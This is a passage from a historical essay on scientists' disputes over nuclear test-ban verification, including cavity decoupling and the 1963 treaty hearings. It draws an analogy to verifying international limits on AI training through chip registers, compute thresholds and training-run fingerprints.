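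American diplomats gave the data to the Soviet delegation in January 1959. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that this "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered". Soviet scientists objected that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within the margin of error. They were right, since such estimates could be off by 0.4.

At another technical conference in Geneva late that year, the two sides drew different lines through the data from the same explosions. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives both formulas, where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

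American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least that strong, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000. Barth found that every scientist took his own country's side, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to ban tests.

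Later experiments favored the original estimates. Burr and Montford call the American revision erroneous, and by 1963 American officials thought that stations outside the Soviet Union could detect underground tests there as well as they had expected in 1958 that a network with posts inside the country would. But the critics of 1959 were right that the evidence was thin. The experts had based a worldwide system on one small explosion, so they had been partly lucky. Jacobson and Stein suspect that hopes for a more orderly world had made Eisenhower's science advisers too confident.

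### Latter's big hole

In January 1958, before the new data arrived, Teller had compared a test ban to Prohibition and predicted that the bootlegger would win. That October he listed his objections to Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, who recorded them in a memorandum attached to his *Note From Gray to Goodpaster*. Teller said the Americans at Geneva had first asked for 650 control posts, and even that number might not have been enough. Inspectors could prove that an underground test had occurred only by finding radioactivity, and he put the chance that any one drill hole would hit it at about 1 in 40,000. He also said that scientists agreed on the facts but interpreted them differently, largely because of their motives.

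After the Geneva conference, Teller asked colleagues at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to evade the network. They considered exploding a nuclear device inside a huge porous container like an eggshell, or one that would expand like a lung. Albert Latter, Teller's co-author on *Our Nuclear Future*, had the best idea. He proposed decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal.

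An ordinary underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which produces a strong seismic wave. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so its pressure is much lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the wave is far weaker. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of about 300. If the signal rises in proportion to the yield, as the American formula assumed, then for a 20-kiloton explosion:

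apparent yield = 20 kilotons ÷ 300 ≈ 0.07 kilotons

A bomb more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima would shake the ground only as much as 70 tons of ordinary explosive, far too little for the Geneva network to identify.

The cavity would have to be very large. *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and colleagues, 1960) used a figure of 70 cubic meters for each ton of yield. A 20-kiloton explosion would therefore need 1.4 million cubic meters, a sphere about 140 meters across. The calculations placed such cavities about 900 meters underground.

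Bethe had told the Geneva conference that a cavity would not muffle an explosion. When he and Eisenhower's other science advisers saw Latter's theory that it would, in January 1959, he accepted it at once. Later that year the American delegation chose him to explain it to the Soviet scientists, who knew he wanted a ban and would be less likely to suspect a trick. Panofsky (2005), in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe*, recalls that the Soviet scientists were stunned but did not dispute the physics. However, the official transcripts, which Barth used, record a good deal of dispute, including one Soviet scientist's argument that a large cavity might even strengthen the signal.

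Meanwhile a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner was studying how to improve the network. In March 1959 it reported that using 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10, along with better ways of recognizing earthquakes, would reduce the number of doubtful earthquakes from 1,500 a year to 300. It said only that decoupling could weaken signals "by a factor of ten or more", although Latter had told the panel the factor was 300 and Bethe had estimated 700. Jacobson and Stein call this understatement "grossly misleading".

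The government also kept Latter's decoupling theory secret until December 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Opponents of a ban therefore spent most of that year arguing in public about the Nevada data, although decoupling worried them more. Supporters couldn't answer the decoupling objection because nobody was allowed to state it.

### Vela, Gnome and Sterling

The Berkner panel recommended spending about $53 million on research over two years, and the Defense Department set up the Vela program to detect nuclear explosions underground, on the surface and at high altitude. Government funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, according to Barth. The first experiments on decoupling used ordinary explosives in a salt dome. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes eight shots in two spherical chambers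 and nine in packed holes for comparison. The results supported the principle of decoupling, but the largest shot used only about a ton of explosive.

Vela's research, which might have answered the doubts about a ban, also needed nuclear explosions, which the United States had suspended. In 1960 officials proposed using outdated bombs that Soviet observers could inspect, to show that nobody was developing new weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that members of Congress resisted because they feared voters would think the Russians were getting something for nothing. The research therefore had to wait until testing resumed.

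In December 1961 the Gnome test, the first explosion of Project Plowshare, set off 3.1 kilotons in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Vela seismologists used it to study how signals travel. Stations to the east recorded much stronger signals than stations at similar distances to the west, so formulas based on Nevada did not hold everywhere. The explosion also left a chamber in the salt that was still standing when engineers tunneled into it months later, so one nuclear explosion could evidently create a cavity for another.

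The Vela program tested decoupling in Mississippi. In 1964, a 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion called Salmon made a cavity about 17 meters in radius in a salt dome. On December 3, 1966, researchers set off a 0.38-kiloton explosion, called Sterling, inside the cavity. *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* describes it as the first decoupled underground nuclear detonation. Seismologists found that the cavity had reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70.

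| A 20-kiloton explosion | Apparent yield | Magnitude by the American formula |
|---|---|---|
| In packed rock | 20 kilotons | 5.0 |
| In a cavity, with Sterling's factor of 70 | 0.29 kilotons | 3.1 |
| In a cavity, with the theory's factor of 300 | 0.07 kilotons | 2.5 |

The two factors are not strictly comparable. Latter's was for a cavity in salt relative to the Rainier explosion in soft volcanic rock, while Sterling's was for a cavity in salt relative to an explosion in salt. Sterling's cavity was also a little small, at about 54 cubic meters per ton instead of 70. Even so, the hidden explosion in the table is more than four times as conspicuous with the measured factor as with the theoretical one. Latter was right that decoupling would work, and the measured factor of 70 was still a serious problem for monitors.

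### What a secret test would have been worth

A method of cheating can be sound physics and still be a poor reason to refuse a treaty, because the cheater has to carry it out unnoticed and gain something from it. In a 1960 speech that appears in the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Goal of Peace* (1960), Teller said that a country could build an inconspicuous hole for a 100-kiloton test at moderate cost. By Latter's figure, the hole would need a volume of 7 million cubic meters, equal to a sphere nearly 240 meters across. Digging it with nuclear explosives could give the cheater away. The Salmon explosion, which made the cavity for the Sterling test, had 14 times Sterling's yield. At that ratio, a country would have to set off an undisguised explosion of about 280 kilotons to make room for a secret one of 20.

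The Soviet Union did something like this at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates the first explosion to 1971 and the second, in the same place, to 1976. The second released roughly 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity too small to muffle it fully, and stations abroad recorded it. For tests of about a kiloton, the dissenters had a much better case, because the hole would be only about 50 meters across and oil companies already stored their products in large underground caverns.

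Teller's associates also suggested that the Soviet Union might test in space, perhaps behind the moon, with one rocket carrying the bomb and another the instruments. A panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky agreed that this was possible but found that it would divert so much effort from other Soviet military work that American security might benefit. Both Bethe and Teller endorsed the panel's report.

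Supporters of a ban did not need to catch every test. American negotiators at one point wanted to inspect about 20 percent of the unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union each year. If inspectors chose them at random, the chance that a series of *n* secret tests would escape inspection is:

P(escape) = 0.8ⁿ

One test would escape 80 percent of the time, but a series of ten only 11 percent. Teller could reply that an inspection might find nothing, given his odds on drilling, and that a decoupled test might not produce a noticeable tremor. Supporters could reply that developing a weapon usually takes several tests, and that defectors and spies might reveal the tests.

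Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told colleagues that the United States faced a greater risk without a ban than with one. Under a ban, the Soviet Union might gain something from a few small secret tests, but without a treaty it could conduct as many large ones as it liked. Teller's best answer was that without a treaty the United States could test too, whereas under a ban only the dishonest side would make progress. He was right that the American government would find it much harder to cheat than the Soviet government would. But he never showed that small secret tests were so valuable that they would outweigh the benefits of stopping all the others.

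Teller also overstated his case. In the 1960 speech he said, "There are no technical methods to police a test ban," after conceding that monitors could check explosions in the air and underground explosions above 20 kilotons. He recommended that the United States stop testing in the atmosphere whether or not the Soviet Union signed a treaty. The ban that governments agreed to in 1963 avoided most of the verification problem by leaving out underground tests, but Teller opposed it anyway. He evidently had other reasons for opposing a ban, and doubts about verification were perhaps not the main one.

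The arguments about loopholes still had a large effect, because each one led American officials to demand a bigger inspection system, and the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, warned in 1960 that plans for technical monitoring were "getting out of hand" and becoming too elaborate to carry out, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Jacobson and Stein add that some officials who disliked a ban found it convenient to demand a huge control organization, since they could obstruct the ban this way without attacking it openly. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year and the Americans wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy would consider five or six. Critics of the comprehensive test ban used the decoupling argument again in the 1990s, according to the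 Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

### Whether China would stop

The rivalry argument about AI has the same form, with China in place of the Soviet Union. It came up as soon as an open letter asked laboratories, in March 2023, to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. The argument is strongest against a limit that the United States adopts alone, since Chinese companies could carry on. It is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, where it depends on whether China would sign and whether anyone could catch it cheating.

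Not all Chinese scientists want to race. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award in 2000, joined Hinton and Bengio in calling on governments to prepare for extreme risks from AI. His views don't show what the Chinese government would do, any more than Pauling's showed what Eisenhower would do.

The incentives to violate an AI agreement may differ from the incentives to violate a test ban. A secret nuclear test would improve a country's weapons, but if Hinton and Bengio are right, a country that secretly built a superintelligence might lose control of it, and its people might die with everyone else. Hinton has argued that governments could cooperate on this danger for the same reason that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war. But the danger would deter only a government that believed in it. Leaders who agreed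 with LeCun would see large benefits and little risk, so the scientific dispute over extinction also affects how far countries can trust each other.

### Chips, data centers and training runs

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with computing power, because chips are easier to find than ideas or software. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, make most of those chips. Inspectors could therefore keep a register of chips and check where they are. They could also use satellite images and electricity use to look for large data centers.

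A rough calculation shows what size of violation they might catch. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in practice. So:

training time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds

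With 100,000 chips, the training would take 29 days, but the data center would use around 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. With 1,000 chips, inspectors would have much more trouble finding the site, but the training would take about eight years.

Algorithmic progress weakens this safeguard. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, the violator with 1,000 chips could wait two years and then train an equally capable model in one year. Newer chips would shorten the time further. Better algorithms could let a country hide a capable model in a small data center, much as decoupling let it hide a large explosion behind a small signal. Seismologists could catch up because the physics of decoupling stayed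 the same, but nobody knows how much more efficient AI training can become.

A treaty could lower its threshold every year, but it would then cover more ordinary computing. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement that would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. It would also restrict some research on algorithms. This is logical but very hard to police, because a researcher can have a good idea without using any chips.

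Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that works roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code that doesn't reveal the model itself.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
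3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and compare their fingerprints with the record.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

The method would reduce the kind of fear of espionage that made the Soviet government resist inspections, though inspectors would still need a secure way to examine the record. It works best for a single long training run. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is having a model attempt problems, which looks to an outsider a lot like serving customers. Forbidden training would then be hard to tell from ordinary computing, much as small nuclear explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes.

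In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Some use features built into chips, some use separate monitoring devices, and some rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. They concluded that governments could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment. In 1958, the Geneva experts likewise recommended a control station that nobody had built. American engineers did not have a working prototype until October 1960.

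AI inspectors would have some advantages over seismologists. A large training run lasts for weeks and many employees know about it, while an explosion is over in an instant. Researchers could also test their methods cheaply by having one team try to hide a training run while another looks for it, without waiting for permission to set off an explosion. But a spy can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, and a country that stole one would have no training run for inspectors to find.

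### Which skeptics need the argument

Teller relied heavily on the rivalry argument. He agreed that nuclear weapons were terrible and wanted more of them only because the Soviet Union had them. The AI skeptics depend much less on that argument. LeCun thinks machines will not wipe people out, so he would consider a ban on superintelligence pointless even if every country obeyed it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, he said it showed that open models were overtaking closed ones, and that people were wrong to conclude that China was overtaking the United States. Jordan's complaint that superintelligence is science fiction also has nothing to do with China.

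After DeepSeek's release, Ng warned that if the United States kept obstructing open models, Chinese ones would dominate and spread China's values. This is an argument against American restrictions, not against a treaty that China also obeyed. In 2023 he had also objected to the proposed pause, saying that only governments could make every laboratory stop and that they shouldn't try. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that limits on who may build powerful AI would hold, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost is falling. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse.

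The investor Marc Andreessen has relied on the argument about rivalry more than any of these scientists have. In 2023 he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it. Like Strauss, he is influential but not a scientist. Some people who take extinction seriously, such as Hinton, also doubt that countries would stop developing AI. Better verification might persuade some of them that a treaty could work, but LeCun would still see no reason to sign one.

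## How American leaders chose between nuclear scientists

Scientists gave presidents and senators conflicting accounts of fallout, clean weapons and cheating on a test ban, and hardly any of the politicians could check the physics. Leaders had faced the same difficulty once before, when deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, and that decision shaped how the two groups of scientists regarded each other for the next decade.

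### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In response, Teller and Lawrence lobbied officials, military officers and members of Congress for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. In October the Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of senior scientists and engineers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. All eight members at the meeting advised against a crash program.

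They gave an energetic effort to build a hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. Their main objection was that the bomb could be made as powerful as anyone liked, so it would be useful mostly for destroying cities. Rabi and the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. They reasoned that a country that broke the pledge would have to test its bomb, and that the United States could detect the test and, if it had to, retaliate with the atomic bombs it already owned.

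Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee. Strauss, then an ordinary commissioner, disagreed and took his case to President Truman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, also wanted the bomb. On January 31, 1950, Truman held a final meeting of about seven minutes, asked whether the Soviet Union could build one too, and ordered the work to proceed.

Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, complains that Truman asked scientists no questions and listened only to people who were eager to build the bomb. Rabi said many years later that he had never forgiven Truman for "buckling under pressure". Truman could have asked more questions, but the answers might not have changed his mind. The scientists disagreed mainly about whether the country could safely do without a weapon that the Soviet Union might build, and physicists have no special authority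 on that question.

In 1954 the commission, by then under Strauss, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. Teller testified against him and Rabi for him. Many physicists never forgave Teller, so by the time a test ban became a serious possibility, the scientists who disagreed about it already distrusted one another.

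### Rabi's visit to Eisenhower

Eisenhower got on better with scientists than Truman had. He met Rabi after the war, when he became president of Columbia University. According to Rigden, Eisenhower said he was always happy to see one of the university's employees, and Rabi told him that the professors weren't employees, they were the university. The two became friends. Brotherhood of the Bomb reports that in August 1956 Eisenhower told Strauss the country could safely accept a test ban because Rabi had told him American weapons were superior. Ten months later, Lawrence and Teller promised him clean weapons if testing continued.

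In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket that carried it was powerful enough to suggest that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach the United States. On October 29 Rabi came to the White House as chairman of the government's Science Advisory Committee. Andrew Goodpaster took notes, which the State Department has published.

Rabi argued that day that the government should consider stopping all tests at once, for a reason unrelated to fallout. His committee believed that the warhead for the new Soviet missile would have a weakness that early American warheads had shared. If the United States set off a 100-kiloton explosion some 30 kilometers up and within several miles of an incoming warhead, the warhead would go off too early and produce only a weak explosion. Soviet designers would surely find and correct the fault if they kept testing.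 Rabi said it was a tragedy that the tests had not stopped before the latest Soviet series.

Eisenhower objected on political grounds. He had recently turned down Stassen's proposal for an early suspension and did not see how he could explain a sudden reversal to the public or his allies. Strauss doubted the committee's assumptions and added that Soviet spies could always "steal our secrets". Goodpaster asked whether the Soviet Union might test without anyone knowing.

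At this meeting, Rabi said Eisenhower had made a great mistake in accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence. Eisenhower asked whether the rival groups respected each other. Rabi replied only that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Goodpaster took this as a sort of yes. But Eisenhower wrote in his diary that he had learned of antagonisms so bitter that the scientists could hardly work together, and that Rabi's group and the Lawrence–Teller group barely communicated.

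Eisenhower had asked the commission's scientists and the others to meet and agree on a common view. This made sense if they disagreed because they had seen different data, but a meeting was less likely to help if they disagreed about how far to trust the Soviet government, or disliked each other too much to be persuaded. He also wanted the secretary of state to study the proposal, since even scientists who agreed with each other could not have told him how the allies would react. By the end of the meeting Rabi had retreated a little, saying that his group wanted the government only to study a halt.

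The experts had still not reached a common view by January 1958. National Security Council minutes, put online by the human-rights group ICAAD, record Eisenhower's "great concern" about this. Teller had just published an article doubting that any inspection system would work, while Rabi wanted to stop testing if there was adequate inspection. Eisenhower observed that Stassen believed one group of scientists and Strauss followed the other. This looks like good evidence that officials choose the experts who suit them. The evidence is stronger for Strauss, who had promoted new weapons since 1949, than for Stassen, whose job was to find an agreement and who may have been genuinely persuaded that one was practical.

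### A science adviser and a committee

Eisenhower had meanwhile changed which scientists had access to him. At a meeting on October 15, two weeks before the one about Soviet warheads, Rabi's committee had urged him to appoint a full-time science adviser. Rigden quotes Bethe, who was there, as calling it an "unforgettable hour" that completely changed his opinion of the president. In November Eisenhower gave the job to James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members included Rabi and Bethe but not Teller or Lawrence.

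The National Security Council then tried the other obvious method and put people from the rival agencies on a single panel. Bethe chaired it, and its members came from the science committee, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. The State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* gives their findings of March 1958. They agreed on a good deal:

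- About 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, with mobile inspectors and some flights overhead, could identify every kind of nuclear test except small ones underground.
- The Soviet Union and China had some 2,500 earth tremors a year above the size the panel considered. About 45 seismic stations could identify 88 percent of them as earthquakes, leaving about 300 in doubt.
- By the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead, although Soviet warheads would probably meet most Soviet needs.
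- The weapons laboratories would decline during a suspension, at a rate that depended on how long their staff expected it to last.

The panel could not agree on what Eisenhower most needed to know, whether a halt to testing would help or hurt the United States militarily. Its members blamed a lack of time. But they also had to weigh a small American lead against the harm to the laboratories and the chance of secret Soviet tests, and they could still have disagreed about that with more time. When Bethe presented the report, Secretary of State Dulles asked searching questions. Bethe recalled that most of the others listened "in stony silence".

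In April the science committee considered the same report without the representatives of the Pentagon and the weapons program. It recommended, with one dissenting vote, that tests stop after that summer's series in the Pacific. It told Eisenhower that a halt would preserve an American technical advantage that further testing would destroy. Eisenhower now had something like a common view, but mainly because the people most likely to dissent were not on the committee. Cross's hypothesis that experts have more influence when they agree fits what happened next, but it doesn't account for a president's ability to produce agreement by choosing the members.

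That spring, Time reported that the administration's sharpest private split over Cold War strategy had become public at a Senate subcommittee, where Teller and Strauss argued against suspending nuclear tests and Bethe and Jay Orear, a Columbia physicist, argued for it.

### Why Eisenhower stopped the tests

Dulles had more to do with the decision than any scientist. He cared about the country's reputation, and so did Eisenhower, who had complained as early as 1954 that everyone seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 Dulles had four disarmament advisers, two of them retired generals, hear Strauss, Killian and the deputy secretary of defense. He reported in a memorandum to Eisenhower (State Department, 1958) that Killian had made a "persuasive case" that more tests would help Soviet designers more than American ones. But Dulles himself argued that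 slight military gains were not worth the "moral isolation of the United States".

Strauss, who had left the commission, protested to Eisenhower in person on August 20. Eisenhower answered that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future", according to Strauss's record of the conversation, which Burr and Montford summarize. Two days later Eisenhower announced that he would suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same.

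Eisenhower and Dulles probably already wanted a halt for other reasons before Killian's committee made its scientific case, and the committee made a halt respectable by assuring them that it would not endanger the country. Leaders who want a limit can use friendly scientists as an excuse just as easily as leaders who don't. Still, the reassurance mattered. For four years Eisenhower had wanted to improve the country's image but had not stopped the tests, and for most of that time Strauss was his main source of scientific advice about them.

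### Teller's complaint about the record

Teller was now an outsider. On December 10, 1958, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing a permanent ban, he visited Strauss, who wrote down the conversation the same day. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1958) records Teller as saying that the scientists behind the suspension were Rabi, Bethe and the physicist Robert Bacher, who had all bitterly opposed the hydrogen bomb. He said their advice, "whether sincere or innocent", had been "invariably wrong".

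An official who can't judge an argument may reasonably look at the record of the person making it. But the record was more mixed than Teller claimed. The advisory committee on which Rabi served correctly judged in 1949 that a hydrogen bomb was probably feasible within five years. Calculations in 1950 showed that the design Teller was then promoting would not work, and American scientists tested a successful device in 1952 only after he and Ulam had found a different design. Whether the committee was wrong to advise against the bomb depends on whether Soviet leaders would have kept a pledge, which we can't tell from the record because nobody asked them for one. On the detection of underground tests, Teller had a better recent example in Bethe's mistake about decoupling, which Bethe admitted the following month.

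Teller wanted to make a public statement and was prepared to resign as director of Livermore. Strauss suggested a letter to the president instead. Teller feared that the White House staff would pass it to Killian and that Eisenhower would get only "a brief and disparaging version", or nothing. Strauss remembered what Rabi had said about Teller and Lawrence the year before, and thought this was probably right. He advised Teller to send the letter through Goodpaster and encouraged him to speak frankly to Vice President Nixon, whom Teller was seeing that afternoon.

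Each camp believed, with some reason, that the other had influenced the president unfairly. In June 1957 Eisenhower heard the case for clean weapons with no critic in the room, and in 1958 he got most of his advice about a ban from a committee that favored one. He would have done better to hear both sides argue in front of him, although the October 1957 meeting suggests that he might have disliked it.

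Lawrence's position had since changed. Colleagues on the American delegation to the Geneva experts' conference expected him to resist a ban, but Bethe recalled being surprised at how willing he was to accept one. Lawrence, who died that August, was the one opponent of a ban who might have persuaded the others to reconsider.

### A technical question becomes a political one

The suspension let Eisenhower put off choosing between the scientists. It stopped the fallout and kept negotiations going, and he could end it at any time. The quarrel continued early in 1959, when the commission and the Pentagon argued for resuming tests that produced little fallout. Time reported that members of the science committee, one of them speaking anonymously, "loosed a bitter counterattack". In the summer Eisenhower overruled both agencies and extended the suspension by two months.

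Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, succeeded Killian that July. In November he told Eisenhower that a new review had found no immediate need to test, and that tests would bring valuable progress over a longer period, though nobody could estimate how much. According to notes published by the State Department, he concluded that whether to continue the suspension was now a political rather than a technical judgment.

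This was good advice, which advisers seldom give because it reduces their own importance. Two years of studies had narrowed the factual disagreement, but Eisenhower still had to judge how much uncertain progress in weapons was worth giving up for an uncertain treaty. In the same conversation he said he was getting the impression that nuclear disarmament was impossible and that the country would probably have to keep improving its weapons.

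By then Eisenhower had already found a way to avoid part of the dispute. In March 1959, after reading articles about strontium-90, he told Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter that he was coming to favor a ban on atmospheric tests only. Other State Department notes show that he thought the greatest benefit would be an inspection system that neither side could veto. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the commission, had been pressing for a similar plan since January. Dulles had rejected it then because it would let the Soviet Union blame the United States for breaking off the talks. In April Eisenhower formally proposed a ban on tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometers, and Khrushchev turned it down in favor of a complete ban.

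### The Senate hearings of 1963

Khrushchev changed his mind in the summer of 1963, and on August 5 the American, British and Soviet governments signed the partial test ban treaty. The Senate still had to approve it by a two-thirds vote. Its hearings that August gave the scientists their most prominent chance to argue about the treaty in public.

Los Alamos's director, Norris Bradbury, testified for the treaty, as did Kistiakowsky and Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Livermore's director, John Foster, testified against it with Teller and Strauss. So officials could not simply defer to the laboratories. Of Livermore's four directors since 1952, Herbert York and Harold Brown supported the treaty, while Teller and Foster opposed it. Time reported that Brown, by then the Pentagon's head of research, told the senators he was "a dear personal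 friend of Edward's" but disagreed with Teller.

The scientists argued mostly about missile defense. Teller thought that Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962 had probably given the Soviet Union a "decisive lead", and that the United States could not perfect a defense against missiles without testing in the atmosphere. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a report in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the test ban treaty, reproduces his most alarming scenario. The Soviet Union might install a missile defense, renounce the treaty in a day and set off 100 to 500 explosions in the next week to test the system. If the system failed, the Soviets would have lost a treaty, but if it succeeded, "they will have won the world".

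The supporters had several answers:

- Brown said that the hard part of missile defense was to spot warheads early, tell them from decoys and deal with many at once, and most of this had little to do with nuclear tests.
- York compared the defense to a tortoise and the offense to a hare that would win as long as it stayed awake. He advised spending the effort on missiles that could get through.
- Kistiakowsky pointed out that a new weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so a few months' delay in resuming tests would seldom matter.
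- McNamara said that Soviet designers were ahead only in bombs of tens of megatons, which his country had repeatedly chosen not to build. Below a few megatons the American weapons were better.

Teller was right, as McNamara conceded, that engineers could not fully test underground how well a warhead withstood a nearby blast. But the supporters had the stronger argument overall. Neither country ever built a defense that could have stopped a large missile attack, and the main difficulties were the ones Brown had described. The Soviet Union never staged the sudden week of tests that Teller feared.

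Many senators could not tell who was right. Thomas Kuchel, a California Republican, asked Libby how he would decide as a senator when scientists and generals disagreed. Libby, the chemist who had joined Teller in proposing a limited moratorium in 1958, said that Kuchel would have to make up his own mind.

J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the fight for the treaty, counted witnesses instead. In the Senate debate of September 11, reproduced in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he said that every witness but one thought the United States was ahead and the treaty worth its risks. "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller," he said, adding that the others had equal reputations. His count was wrong on the second point, since Foster and Strauss had also testified against the treaty. The reply was still effective because it presented Teller, who had been speaking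 as the voice of half the profession, as one eccentric among many experts.

### The price of the treaty

The Joint Chiefs probably influenced more votes than the scientists did. That April they had argued for testing "in all environments", and if they had opposed the treaty in August the Senate would very likely have rejected it. They now testified that its military disadvantages were real but acceptable, provided that the government adopted four safeguards:

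1. a comprehensive program of underground tests
2. strong weapons laboratories
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
4. better methods of detecting foreign tests

General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force admitted that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already initialed it. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers, told a closed hearing that it was not in the national interest. John Stennis's subcommittee on military preparedness then reported that the treaty had "serious—perhaps even formidable" disadvantages. But Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, announced his support the same day, and President Kennedy wrote to him and the Democratic leader promising to carry out the safeguards. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 votes more than the two-thirds majority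 it needed.

Nobody at the hearings seriously disputed the safeguards, though several witnesses worried that they would speed up the arms race. The administration said it would do more underground testing than it had planned. The United States conducted roughly 1,050 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, about 700 of them after the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty over Teller's objections, but the laboratories kept their work, which was much of what he had wanted.

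The scientists' disagreement did less damage in 1963 than in the earlier negotiations, partly because the treaty avoided the hardest technical question. FAS noted that the hearings included little discussion of detection. Brown testified that a cheater would have to keep atmospheric tests below about a kiloton to be reasonably sure of escaping notice, and nobody offered a technical argument for on-site inspectors. So even senators who remained confused about missile defense could be fairly sure that the other side would not get away with much cheating.

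### Carter and the laboratory directors

President Jimmy Carter wanted a comprehensive test ban and opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1977. The Soviet government, more flexible than before, agreed to suspend peaceful nuclear explosions and accepted, in principle, foreign seismic equipment on its territory and inspections by invitation. As verification became less of an obstacle, the argument among American scientists shifted to whether U.S. weapons would still work after years without tests.

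Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore met Carter in June 1978 and told him that only a nuclear explosion could prove that a repaired weapon worked. They said that materials in a weapon age, manufacturers stop making some of the parts, and an identical-looking replacement may behave differently. In August, Bradbury and two other experienced weapons scientists, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, disagreed in a letter to Carter. They argued that inspections and non-nuclear tests had uncovered most past problems and that engineers could keep the weapons reliable by rebuilding them to the original specifications.

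Agnew later took credit for changing Carter's mind, and he deserves some of it. Between the spring and September, the American position went from a five-year ban to a three-year ban, after which testing could resume. But Carter had first sought a permanent ban, and he had already given that up before he met the directors. The Joint Chiefs and his energy secretary, James Schlesinger, also opposed a lasting ban, and Carter was trying to save his political support for a separate treaty limiting missiles and bombers. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ruined relations, and the talks ended the next year without an agreement.

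Of all the episodes, this one best fits the idea that scientific opposition itself weakens support for a limit. Carter favored a limit, heard from scientists who opposed it, and drew back further. The directors had an advantage over Bradbury and his colleagues because they were formally responsible for the weapons. A president who ignored the current directors would be blamed if a weapon failed, but would face little criticism for ignoring retired experts.

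### The bargain of 1995

President Bill Clinton dealt with the reliability problem by funding an alternative to testing. In this program, called stockpile stewardship, scientists take apart aging weapons, study how their materials change, run laboratory experiments and simulate explosions on supercomputers. The program included the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which uses giant lasers to produce small fusion reactions.

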